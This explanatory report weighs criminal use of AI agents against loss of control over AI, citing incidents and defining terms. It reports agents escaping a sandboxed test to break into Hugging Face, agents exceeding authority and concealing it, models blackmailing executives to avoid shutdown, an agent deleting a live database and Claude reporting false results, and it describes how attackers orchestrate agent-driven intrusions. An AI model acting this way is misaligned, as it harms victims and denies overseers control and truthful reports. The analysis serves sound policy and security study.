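# Criminal use of AI agents and loss of control over AI: which threat deserves priority

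## What counts as criminal misuse and what counts as loss of control

AI agents are computer programs that use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. They write software, search company files, buy things and send email, often with nobody watching each step. The same abilities help in breaking into computers, and criminals and government-backed hackers have used agents to do so. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to.

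These developments have added to a dispute over how defenders and governments should divide their money and attention. Many security specialists think the misuse of agents is the more immediate danger and should come first. Others think losing control of AI systems would be worse, might be irreversible, and calls for preparation now. They disagree partly about facts and partly about terms, since one writer may classify an incident as hacking while another treats it as a sign that humans are losing control.

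### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so that it can plan, act, read the result and act again. The model itself only produces text, and the software around it, called the agent framework, turns some of that text into actions. When the model writes a request to open a file or load a web page, the framework carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes the same cycle of planning, reasoning and tool use.

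Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find a train to Lyon for under 80 euros and put it in the calendar. The model first writes a short plan to search, compare and make the entry. It then calls a search tool. When the site returns an error, the model reads it and tries another site. After making the calendar entry, it checks the entry against the request. It stops when it judges the task finished or reaches a limit the operator has set. For larger jobs, a supervisor agent may split the goal into tasks, hand them to other agents and judge the results.

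The loop's weak point is the check, because the model that made the plan often also decides whether it worked. A bad judgement can therefore go uncorrected for many turns. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted its stock to what the staff liked. But it also kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss.

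What an agent can damage depends largely on its tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) divides these into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending money. An agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user but cannot itself move funds or delete a database. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public servers and found that action tools grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads measure what people installed, not what their agents then did with it. Stein treats autonomy separately, since it depends on how the operator configures the agent. The same coding agent can ask for approval at every step or run through many steps from one instruction.

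### The stages of an intrusion

Most break-ins follow a similar course, whoever carries them out. The attacker first looks for organisations with machines that anyone can reach from the internet, and finds out which of those machines run software with known flaws and who works there. The attacker may then get in through a software flaw, with a stolen password or by tricking an employee with an email. The first machine rarely holds much of value, so the attacker moves through the network, collecting more passwords and using them to reach other machines, then finds the files worth having and copies them out. Finally, a criminal makes money by demanding payment to unlock the files or keep them private, or by selling the data or the access to somebody else. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same sequence, and add that attackers try to keep their access to a system for as long as they need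 it.

An agentic intrusion is a break-in in which AI agents choose and carry out most of the steps. Much of the work consists of looking around, trying something, reading the error and trying again, so it suits an agent's loop. The term "agentic intrusion" doesn't specify a motive. An agent that strays from a harmless task could find a target, get in, move around and copy data just as a thief's agent would, and a victim reading the logs might see no difference for some time. Only extortion or sale of the data clearly points to a person who wants money, and that usually comes after the damage is done.

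### Misuse, unauthorised agent action and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. The agent may do exactly what its operator wants.

An unauthorised agent action is something an AI agent does while pursuing a task, without a malicious instruction, that its operator did not permit. It can happen without anyone wanting harm. One possible cause is misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended.

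Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it, as defined in the summary and glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the chapter on the subject, Bengio and colleagues make the second condition stricter: "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". They distinguish such scenarios from present-day cases of AI systems behaving in ways that nobody intended, which they treat as a lesser problem.

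The examples in the table are invented.

| | Who supplied the goal? | Who exceeded whose permission? | Can anyone still stop the system? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | A person who intends harm | The person exceeds the victim's permission, and usually the AI developer's terms of use | Yes. The attacker can switch the agent off, and the victim or the developer may be able to cut its access | A fraudster tells an agent to find dental clinics with outdated software, copy their patient files and draft a ransom demand |
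| **Unauthorised agent action** | An operator with a legitimate task | The agent exceeds the operator's permission, and sometimes a third party's too | Yes, once somebody notices. The operator can end the process and cancel its passwords | A haulage firm asks an agent to reconcile invoices. One is missing, so the agent logs in to a supplier's server with a password from an old email |
| **Loss of control** | Anyone at first, or no one in particular; the systems no longer answer to that person | The systems exceed every permission that people have given them | No, or only at extreme cost | Agents that run a cloud company's data centres lock out its engineers and copy themselves to rented machines abroad faster than anyone can delete the copies |

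The "yes" in the misuse row needs qualification. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for abuse and close an account. It can't do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The criminal can still shut the model down, but nobody on the side of the law can. This is a serious problem for defenders, but it is different from a system that no human can stop.

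Some cases do not fit neatly into any one row. An agent can do damage without exceeding its permissions. The vending-machine agent, for example, was allowed to set prices and set bad ones. That is a mistake, which better training or a spending limit may prevent. Stein groups mistakes and misalignment as one class of risk, separate from misuse, and mentions working agents that deleted live databases. Whether such a deletion was unauthorised depends on what the operator had allowed, which press accounts seldom make clear.

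Prompt injection is harder to classify, but it counts as misuse because the harmful goal comes from a person who means harm. An outsider plants text in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. The operator is innocent and the agent exceeds the operator's permission, so to the company it looks like an unauthorised agent action. Stein also classifies prompt injection as misuse, and reports that criminals have manipulated agents into handing over cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

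Loss of control can overlap with misuse or unauthorised agent action, because those terms describe how a harmful act began, while loss of control describes the position people are in afterwards. For example, a criminal could release agents that he later cannot recall. Bengio and colleagues note a similar possibility, that a person might deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, although they call misalignment the more common concern. Some work against criminals may therefore also reduce the chance of losing control, and a tally that puts each incident under a single heading will not show this overlap.

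### Why the terms run together

Other definitions of loss of control differ from the strict one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares several and finds no common definition. The research institute RAND, for example, defines it as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents alongside the Safety Report's wording, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement on the Hugging Face break-in by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN expert body, uses the test of whether humans can reliably direct,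 constrain or stop an autonomous system.

None of these three wordings specifies whether people can regain control. Under the European or UN wording, an episode lasting one afternoon might qualify as loss of control. As an extreme example, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public sources, notes that a chatbot bypassing one of its own guardrails is technically a case of loss of control. A policy practitioner interviewed for the paper called the concept "poorly defined to date".

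The wider usage has a reasonable motive, since a definition that covers only the final stage gives no warning if control is lost gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* therefore uses a graded scale, whose top level, 5, is the point where corrective measures no longer work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead adopts the Safety Report's strict wording, because it holds that catastrophic cases need a different kind of response. It also distinguishes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible". In the first, people can still regain control if they accept the consequences, which might mean shutting down networks that many others depend on. In the second, the new situation is permanent, though not necessarily fatal to humanity.

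The strict definition of loss of control seems better for comparing the two threats. Much of the case for putting loss of control first rests on the claim that it would be very hard or impossible to reverse, and an incident that staff can end by revoking passwords does not fit that description. If small incidents count, they will be used as evidence that loss of control already happens, while its severity will still be judged by the large ones, making the comparison unfair. It is just as easy to make the opposite error of calling every such incident an ordinary security lapse and concluding that it has no bearing on anything worse.

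By the strict wording, the Hugging Face break-in was an unauthorised agent action rather than a loss of control, because people stopped it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not claim that it was more than that. The Panel warns that stopping one incident gives no assurance about more capable agents, and it declines either to predict a severe loss of control or to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Other writing separates the two ideas less strictly. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, starts from the agents that broke out of tests during the summer and argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind. That warning may well be right, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that control had already been permanently lost.

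"Loss of control" has two further senses. Bengio and colleagues set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own influence fades, even though no system resists them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could make humans lose control without an AI system gaining it. For example, if agents wrecked the equipment engineers use to run a power grid, nobody would control the grid, including the agents.

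### Where state-backed hackers fit

Governments also employ or sponsor hackers, and some of the most detailed accounts of AI agents in use involve these hackers. Such cases count as misuse because a person supplies the goal and the agent does what its operator wants. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues group criminals and state-associated attackers together as malicious users. In a February 2026 interview with Transformer, Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, cited attacks from late 2025 in which an allegedly Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He gave them as an example of how AI's usefulness to hackers is growing faster than the means to detect and block such use.

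Such a case is good evidence of what skilled attackers can do with the tools, and criminals can often get the same tools or similar ones, but it is weaker evidence of what criminals will do. A state service usually wants secrets or hidden access to another country's infrastructure, and it can spend months on a single target without earning anything. A criminal needs to make money and tends to leave a difficult victim for an easier one. The available responses also differ. Police can arrest a criminal and seize the proceeds if the country where he lives cooperates. A government protects its own hackers, so the victim's government turns to public accusation, sanctions or diplomacy. The two categories overlap, since some governments shelter criminal gangs and some state hackers steal money for the state. Still, a count of cybercrime should not include a spying operation merely because the method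 was the same.

### Three meanings of "priority"

People who say that one threat deserves priority may mean any of three things.

They may mean that it needs action soonest. That depends on when work has to start, which can be long before the harm would arrive. A threat ten years away is urgent today if its remedy takes ten years to build. Bengio and colleagues make this point about loss of control, which they say could require substantial advance preparation even though its likelihood and timing remain uncertain.

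People who say one threat deserves priority may mean that it is likely to do the most harm. Risk in this sense combines the probability of a harm with its severity, in the simplest version by multiplying them. A rare disaster can then outweigh a frequent but minor harm, if the estimate of the disaster's probability is reasonably reliable.

People who say a threat deserves priority may mean that the next unit of effort, such as another million euros or ten more engineers, would do the most good there. That depends on how much the effort would reduce the expected harm, which in turn depends on how tractable the problem is and how many people already work on it. By this measure, a moderate threat with a cheap, unused remedy can rank above a very large one that nobody knows how to address.

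An invented example shows that the more urgent threat, the larger threat and the threat that most deserves extra money need not be the same. Suppose threat A has a 90% chance of causing 10 units of damage this year, threat B has a 2% chance of causing 1,000 units some years from now, and work on B can wait a little. A needs action sooner, but B has the larger expected harm, 20 units against 9. Now suppose an extra million euros would cut A's probability from 90% to 60%, preventing 3 units of expected harm, or B's from 2% to 1.9%, preventing 1. The million should go to A, even though B is the bigger threat. If B is so neglected that the same million would cut its probability to 1.5%, spending it on B would prevent 5 units, and the money should go there. Two people could agree on every other number in this example and still disagree about how far the million would reduce B's probability, which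 is also the hardest number to measure.

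## The argument that criminals are the nearer danger

People who work in computer security often argue that defenders should deal with criminals before they worry about uncontrollable AI. They seldom spell out the reasoning in full, but their statements from 2026 fit together into five premises:

1. Criminals already use AI agents against real victims.
2. The criminals supply the intent, so the harm does not depend on an AI system having a goal of its own.
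3. The break-ins by AI companies' own agents happened in tests, with safeguards switched off.
4. Known security measures reduce the harm that criminals do now.
5. Attention and money are limited.

Some people conclude from this only that criminals come first in time, so defenders should act against them before turning to loss of control. Others conclude that criminals are the greater danger. The premises are good reason to act against criminals now, but they don't cover how likely or how bad a loss of control would be, and nobody can tell which danger is greater without that information.

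### Who makes the argument, and what they stand to gain

In August 2026, Eadicicco gathered several versions of the argument for CNN in *AI isn't the biggest cybersecurity problem. People are*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told her that "it's the humans that we need to watch out for" and that AI is just the tool. Adam Meyers, who leads work against hackers at the security company CrowdStrike, considers people the bigger concern because they decide whom to spy on or defraud. Jud Dressler of the cyber insurer Resilience made a narrower claim, that criminals use AI at every stage of an attack but still more or less run the attack themselves. Of the three, only Meyers comes close to calling criminals the greater danger. Etzioni also described that summer's incidents as a canary in the coal mine, so he evidently thinks they matter.

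Juhan Lepassaar heads the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In ERR News' *EU cybersecurity chief*, an interview from about 1 October 2026, he called it inaccurate to say that AI has escaped human control. He argues that a human always directs the agent, and that when it strays, somebody was careless or gave it too much freedom. In *AI risks are real, but they're not what you think*, an opinion piece for the same Estonian broadcaster, Karu agrees that people commit the crimes. He adds that if anything did destroy humanity, it would be people using the software, not the software turning against them.

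*AI in cybersecurity*, a chapter in a 2026 publication by UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, does not support either ranking. Kamga Ngatchou, the master's student who wrote it, says that AI has "democratized" cybercrime by letting novices launch devastating attacks. Yet she considers "rogue AI agents" a bigger threat than the tricks that criminals play on AI systems, such as feeding them corrupted data. Her "rogue" category covers both misuse (attackers' tools that find and exploit flaws unaided) and misalignment (models that, in an experiment, blackmailed executives to avoid being shut down).

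Several of these speakers have a commercial interest in the threat they describe. CrowdStrike sells protection against the people Meyers warns about, and Resilience insures against them. But they also see more break-ins than almost anyone else, which is a good reason to listen to them. Security firms can also make money from stray agents. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, reports that industry executives are telling businesses they can no longer rely on an AI provider's built-in safeguards. In Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026), the head of the security company HelpAG says that incidents like the one at Hugging Face should not happen when basic controls are in place. The industry is therefore more likely to be biased towards believing that the controls it sells are sufficient against either threat.

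Lepassaar suspects a different interest among the heads of large AI companies. He says their warnings sound "a little like an attempt to shift responsibility", since they already have the tools to control their own software. Schneier (2026), in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, similarly complains that the phrase "going rogue" takes the blame off whoever gave the agent its instructions, often an AI company. The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not fit everyone who gives such warnings. The technology journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", which if anything blames the companies. Accepting the warnings also does not require excusing the companies. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view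 of loss of control incidents* argues both that companies should be liable for what their agents do and that nobody has yet solved the problem of controlling agents.

### Real victims, and a forecast from 2025

The claim that criminals already use agents is the best supported of the five. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used several agents together to capture thousands of login credentials.

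Newer evidence goes against Dressler's remark that humans still run the attacks. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) says that Google's analysts reported in November what they believe is the first intrusion with no human involved at any stage. The data they found suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or a state, so it is unclear whether this was a crime. Satter, in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI to steal Tajik government documents, researchers say*, describes another attack with a real victim, but the culprits were apparently spies, so neither case can simply be counted as a crime.

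The security industry had predicted something like this. In February 2025, Mark Stockley of the security firm Malwarebytes warned in Fortune that agents could make "big game" attacks, meaning ransomware attacks on rich and prominent organisations, "an everyday norm, overwhelming security teams" (Vasquez, 2025, *Cybersecurity pros are preparing for a new adversary*). Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Stockley reasoned that gangs had been short of skilled hackers and that agents would remove the shortage. He also suggested that businesses invest in security agents of their own.

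About half of that forecast has come true. In The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms about October 2026. Most reported a sharp rise in break-ins, which many put at between 30% and 100%, and some had to turn victims away, so security teams were overwhelmed, as predicted. The evidence that large attacks have become routine is much weaker. Rapid7 counted 41% more incidents than a year earlier but no more severe ones, and Sophos and Huntress saw no increase.

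### What "a human set the task" proves

Etzioni and Lepassaar are right that a human goal is enough for misuse. If a thief tells an agent to steal files, we can explain the theft without assuming that the agent has motives of its own. In the Tajik case, the hackers told the agent what to do, and it planned and ran the attacks, according to the security company that found their exposed server.

Blame for an agent's actions depends on who set the task and how carefully, but control over the agent depends on whether somebody notices in time and can still intervene. Karu compares an agent to a hammer that falls off scaffolding and hits someone. The hammer chose nothing, so the fault lies with whoever left it there. This is a fair account of blame, but nobody can stop the hammer once it is falling. Karu also concedes that no person stands directly behind every step an automated system takes.

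The person who gives an agent a task is often not watching it. The break-in at Hugging Face went undetected for days, according to the economist Rogoff in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*. The Kazakhstan-linked hackers had set their agent to run certain potentially destructive commands without asking again, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*. Agents can also hide what they do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined 44 cases in which an agent did something its user did not want. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and concealed this, according to *Топ-5 киберугроз*, an article in the Russian magazine Эксперт. METR examined cases that had already gone wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often agents behave this way.

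People may still have been able to stop these agents once they noticed, and at Hugging Face they did. But attackers have released programs that spread far beyond the intended target. Global Initiative, a research network that studies organised crime, cites NotPetya, a self-spreading program used against Ukraine in 2017 and widely blamed on a Russian military unit. It reached more than 100 countries and did at least 10 billion US dollars of damage. Global Initiative leaves open whether the attackers had accepted that risk or had lost control. NotPetya was not an AI agent, and Global Initiative considers loss of control over AI "largely theoretical" so far. Still, NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine even though the people behind it had a clear goal.

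### Tests with the safeguards off

Eadicicco's description of the tests supports the premise. OpenAI had turned off restrictions on high-risk hacking, Anthropic had left out its standard safeguards, and the UK's AI Security Institute had disabled tools that might have limited what the models did. Meyers infers that someone using ChatGPT or Claude will not accidentally break into the FBI, which is a reasonable reassurance for ordinary users.

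The incident is less reassuring about the companies. OpenAI had weakened the models' own restraints and was relying on a sealed test environment to contain the models. It had left that barrier in place, but Rogoff recounts that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software.

Criminals also routinely use AI without safeguards. Global Initiative lists language models, including WormGPT, whose makers deliberately left safeguards out. A criminal may also give an agent a broad goal, many tools and little supervision, roughly as in the tests. The incidents may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent would behave in a well-run office, but a better guide to how it would behave when used by a careless criminal.

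Agents also do damage in everyday use. Global Initiative describes a coding agent from Replit that deleted an entire live database, probably because it misread its task. The accident was small, and it happened without anyone switching off the safeguards for a test.

### Known measures and scarce people

Lepassaar says there is no lack of knowledge about how to build secure systems. In July 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued advice that *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) called excellent. Kevin Curran, a computer scientist quoted by the engineering association IEEE (2026), says companies' everyday weaknesses have changed less than the headlines suggest. If attackers still get in through unpatched servers and stolen passwords, the established fixes should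 still keep many of them out.

The harm these measures prevent is harder to estimate. Kamga Ngatchou recommends least privilege and "zero trust", an approach in which no user, device or AI model gets access without continual checks. She reports that zero trust halves the impact of a data breach on average. Her source is a consultancy's study of Microsoft's zero trust products, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

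Each published patch now also helps attackers target anyone who has not yet installed it. The system that Google found, which its analysts call exploit_agent, compares widely used software before and after a vendor repairs it, infers the flaw, then writes and launches an attack. Lepassaar also concedes that AI models are better at finding flaws than at repairing them, and that the newest can combine several minor flaws, of the kind defenders often leave alone, to break into a system. Known measures work, but organisations have to apply them faster and more thoroughly than most are used to.

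There are too few people to defend against cyberattacks. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes defenders facing a barrage of attacks, newly found flaws and false alarms. On one day in October, the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June.

Concern about loss of control probably doesn't take anything away from this work. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms and finds it largely unsupported, since attention to present harms has held steady or grown. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. The review notes that this doesn't show what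 happens to funding, expertise and regulators' time.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why anyone should not care about both kinds of risk. A company with one small security team has a clear reason, because the same few people would have to do both jobs. A government can pay for both incident response and research on controlling AI, and mostly different people do the two jobs. It could not rely on the research alone to stop criminals, because, as *AI as Normal Technology* points out, neither training a model to behave well nor restraining it from outside helps when the person running it means harm.

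### From the nearer danger to the greater one

A hospital that accepts all this should spend its next hour of security work on criminals. But criminals are also the greater danger only if a loss of control would do less harm, or is so unlikely that its expected harm is smaller. The harm visible today is weak evidence for either claim.

The recent history of cybercrime shows that current damage can be a poor guide to future danger. In February 2024 OpenAI wrote that its models offered only "limited incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking. A year later Vasquez reported that AI-enabled hacking had perhaps been less bad than some feared. Anyone judging by the damage visible then would have ranked agents as a minor threat, but twenty months later security firms were turning victims away. Forecasters of crime at least had decades of earlier crime to work from, while those trying to forecast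 loss of control have no such record because, in the strict sense, it has never happened.

Present evidence deserves some weight. AI as Normal Technology observes that agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. If their abilities keep rising gradually, people may get further warnings and time to act on them. That depends on agents remaining easy to catch, and METR's 25 cases of concealment are a reason not to count on it.

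Franzen, who notes that he is a journalist and not an AI researcher, believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. If it did not, he expects people to fight back with comparably powerful AI systems. But intelligence does not reliably make people benevolent, as intelligent criminals show, and it is unclear why it would make machines so. Fighting back would also require the other AI systems to obey the people using them, which Franzen assumes they would.

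In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Michael Vermeer of RAND calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they all rest on assumptions that nobody can test. Karu likewise dismisses the percentages given for extinction as fiction. If Vermeer and Karu are right, no one should be confident that the chance of extinction is 10%, or that it is negligible. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues accepted in a study that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out".

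Not all security specialists put criminals first. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, distinguishes a person who tells an AI to hack a system from an AI that does so unasked while pursuing an ordinary goal. He considers both dangerous but the unasked kind worse, "because we might never know it happened". An extortionist has to contact the victim to get paid, so the victim finds out. In Schneier's example, an AI designs engine software that passes emissions tests by cheating, and neither the AI nor its programmers are aware that it cheats. With no demand for payment to alert the carmaker, the cheating could go on for years.

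## How attackers divide an intrusion among AI agents

Security companies that investigated a series of intrusions carried out with AI agents between August 2025 and November 2026 describe much the same division of labour in each. A person picks the victims and states the goal, and AI agents then do most of the work of breaking in. The cases differ in how many agents take part and in whether the person or another agent decides what each one does next. In many cases the person came back later, sometimes for the step that made the attack succeed.

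The methods of attack are mostly old, and the change is mainly in how attackers organise the work. Microsoft, which has tracked several groups using an agent framework called ARTEX, found that it relies on existing tools and techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew a similar conclusion about another framework, Cairn: AI had raised the number of break-ins one attacker can attempt but not their complexity, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026).

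### The working parts

Cairn and ARTEX appear in many of these cases. Cairn's developer calls it a general-purpose problem-solving engine and says he did not design it for hacking. ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. ARTEX users can choose a language model from several developers, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The person who published ARTEX in July 2026 withdrew it in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate. In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a commercial edition. Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks.

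The attacker begins by giving an instruction, which can be very short. In the Cairn operations that Unit 42 studied, the attackers often typed little more than a web address and a one-line goal. Another Cairn user, whose campaign is described below, wrote a single paragraph of fewer than 100 Chinese characters to cover hundreds of targets. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* points out that 100 Chinese characters hold about as much as 100 English words, so the instruction was more detailed than the character count suggests.

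In ARTEX, planning agents turn the goal into tasks and hand them to worker agents, which have tools such as a command line for acting on other computers. Cairn works in smaller steps. The model reviews the facts established so far, then picks one action and carries it out. The framework stores the result as a new fact, and the cycle repeats.

The stored facts form a record that all the agents can read and add to. In Cairn it resembles a noticeboard, and in ARTEX it is a graph of linked findings. If one worker discovers an administrator's name and another finds a login page, a third can combine the two. A new agent can also see from the record which approaches have already failed. In a single intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read roughly 1.4 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

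In Cairn, the model judges whether its own steps worked. Cairn continues until the model decides that it has met the goal, until it runs out of options or until the operator stops it. A mistaken judgment does more damage when agents share a record, because the other agents will plan around any false finding that a worker stores as a fact.

The last part is the person, who may supply information that the agents couldn't have found, choose between two routes, or take over when the agents get stuck. In one of Unit 42's cases, an attack on a supplier of semiconductor equipment, the agents started with the addresses of the company's remote-access systems and shared passwords for several of its sites, which somebody had gathered beforehand. Anyone who read only the one-line goal would have overestimated what the agents did unaided.

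### One agent under close direction

In the simplest arrangement, one person directs one agent and reads its output. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal it labelled GTG-2002 had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in this way to steal data from 17 organisations and extort money from them. The criminal did the planning, so the operation didn't need a separate planner or a shared record.

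According to the security company Sysdig, a single hacker used AI agents to automate most of the JadePuffer ransomware attack of July 2026, including writing the attack code, stealing the data and negotiating with the victim (Axios, *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*). At one point an agent rewrote its code in 31 seconds and carried on. One of Sysdig's specialists thinks somebody with no ransomware skills could do the same.

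That may be true of the break-in, but the extortion seems to have gone badly. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios that the model may have made up the bitcoin address for the payment. The attack also failed to encrypt the data in a way that would let the victim recover it. If Walton is right, the agents did damage but may have earned their operator nothing, because a ransom sent to a false address would not reach the operator, and a victim who learns that the files are gone has little reason to pay. An experienced extortionist who checked the demand before it went out would probably have noticed the false address.

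People and agents can also take turns. In a case that Unit 42 investigated separately from the Cairn operations, a Chinese-speaking attacker directed his agent by chat message. The agent looked for vulnerable targets, found tools and started attacks by itself, but the confirmed break-ins came from the attacker's manual work. According to a summary by the security company Deepwatch, the automated attack stalled at systems that required a login. The attacker then used what the agent had learned to break in elsewhere by hand.

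Kaspersky, another security company, found the reverse order in an attack on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The attackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks before bringing in an agent. The agent secured its access within two minutes and spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later it moved to other machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour. The attackers had control of the network's main administrator accounts three to four days after the agent started.

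In the Kaspersky case, the language model ran on the attackers' server, and the program on the victim's machine only carried out the orders it received. The victim's computers therefore showed the same signs of intrusion that defenders already knew how to look for, but the signs appeared much faster.

### A supervisor agent and an executor

An operator who uses one agent has to read each result before deciding on the next step. CrowdStrike reported intrusions at Argentine healthcare organisations in which the attacker had passed this job to a second agent, a supervisor that directed the executor agent. In such an arrangement, the executor needs information only about its current task, and the operator can leave the two agents to work. However, he learns of a mistake only if the supervisor detects it or he reads the logs.

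The best-known case of AI agents directing other agents is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* quotes Anthropic's account at length. The attackers ran several copies of Claude Code in groups, with some coordinating and others carrying out the tasks. They targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in only some cases. Anthropic said the AI performed 80 to 90% of the "tactical operations" independently.

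This percentage measures the agents' share of tactical operations, which are the individual steps of an attack, such as scanning a network or testing a password. An agent can perform thousands of these steps while its operator makes one decision, so a person who chose all the targets and approved every break-in might account for a tiny share of the steps and still have made most of the important decisions. The percentage also depends on what counts as a single operation. It shows that the agents did most of the labour, but not how well they would have done without their operators.

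Critics fairly complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone else to check the claim. Anthropic held the records of what Claude had done, and it also sells Claude, so a story about how capable the model had become could help the company as well as embarrass it. Other companies repeated the 80 to 90% figure anyway. CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* called it "astounding", although CrowdStrike also noted that the attackers' techniques were conventional. However, Anthropic volunteered that Claude had reported false results and that the attackers had to check what it told them, which an advertisement would be unlikely to mention. The cases of autumn 2026, where outside researchers could read the attackers' own servers, make a largely automated intrusion much easier to believe, but they don't confirm the 80 to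 90% figure.

Anthropic has since found that existing ways of classifying attacks do not cover this kind of coordination. It compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that the security industry uses. All of them fitted existing entries, but the catalogue has no entry for orchestration. One attack did not use an unusual number of techniques but stood out because an AI agent had orchestrated it.

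### Many agents at once

A supervisor can direct more than one executor, and an attacker can reuse one instruction on as many targets as he can pay for. Reuters reported the largest published example on 19 October 2026. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for copies of Cairn that users had left open to the public. He found about two dozen in malicious use and could watch the attacks as they happened. One user had stolen a collection of credit card data, and another was trying to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

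The busiest hacker spoke Chinese and began attacking online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September. He ran 14 Cairn control panels, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian news report on NorForge's findings. Of the 1,269 attack projects NorForge tracked, 1,139 belonged to his "cluster", which may be one person or several.

Clubic's *Pour 5000 dollars, un hacker s'introduit dans plus de 100 sites d'entreprises* describes the steps of the intrusions. A program first checked that a shop really took orders. The agents then looked for a way to run their own commands on the shop's server, recording their findings on the shared board and trying another approach when one failed. The hacker wanted lasting access to payment systems to make money from them later.

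By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. A successful intrusion took about 23 hours. At one large company the agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for other systems connected with the company and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on it. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, had assumed that agents would need some supervision for work like this, but he no longer thinks so.

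The harm is harder to establish than the number of break-ins. Reuters could not determine how much data the agents had taken. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the attack had hit a separate website that held only product support material. Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside supplier. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins, while other companies in the data did not reply.

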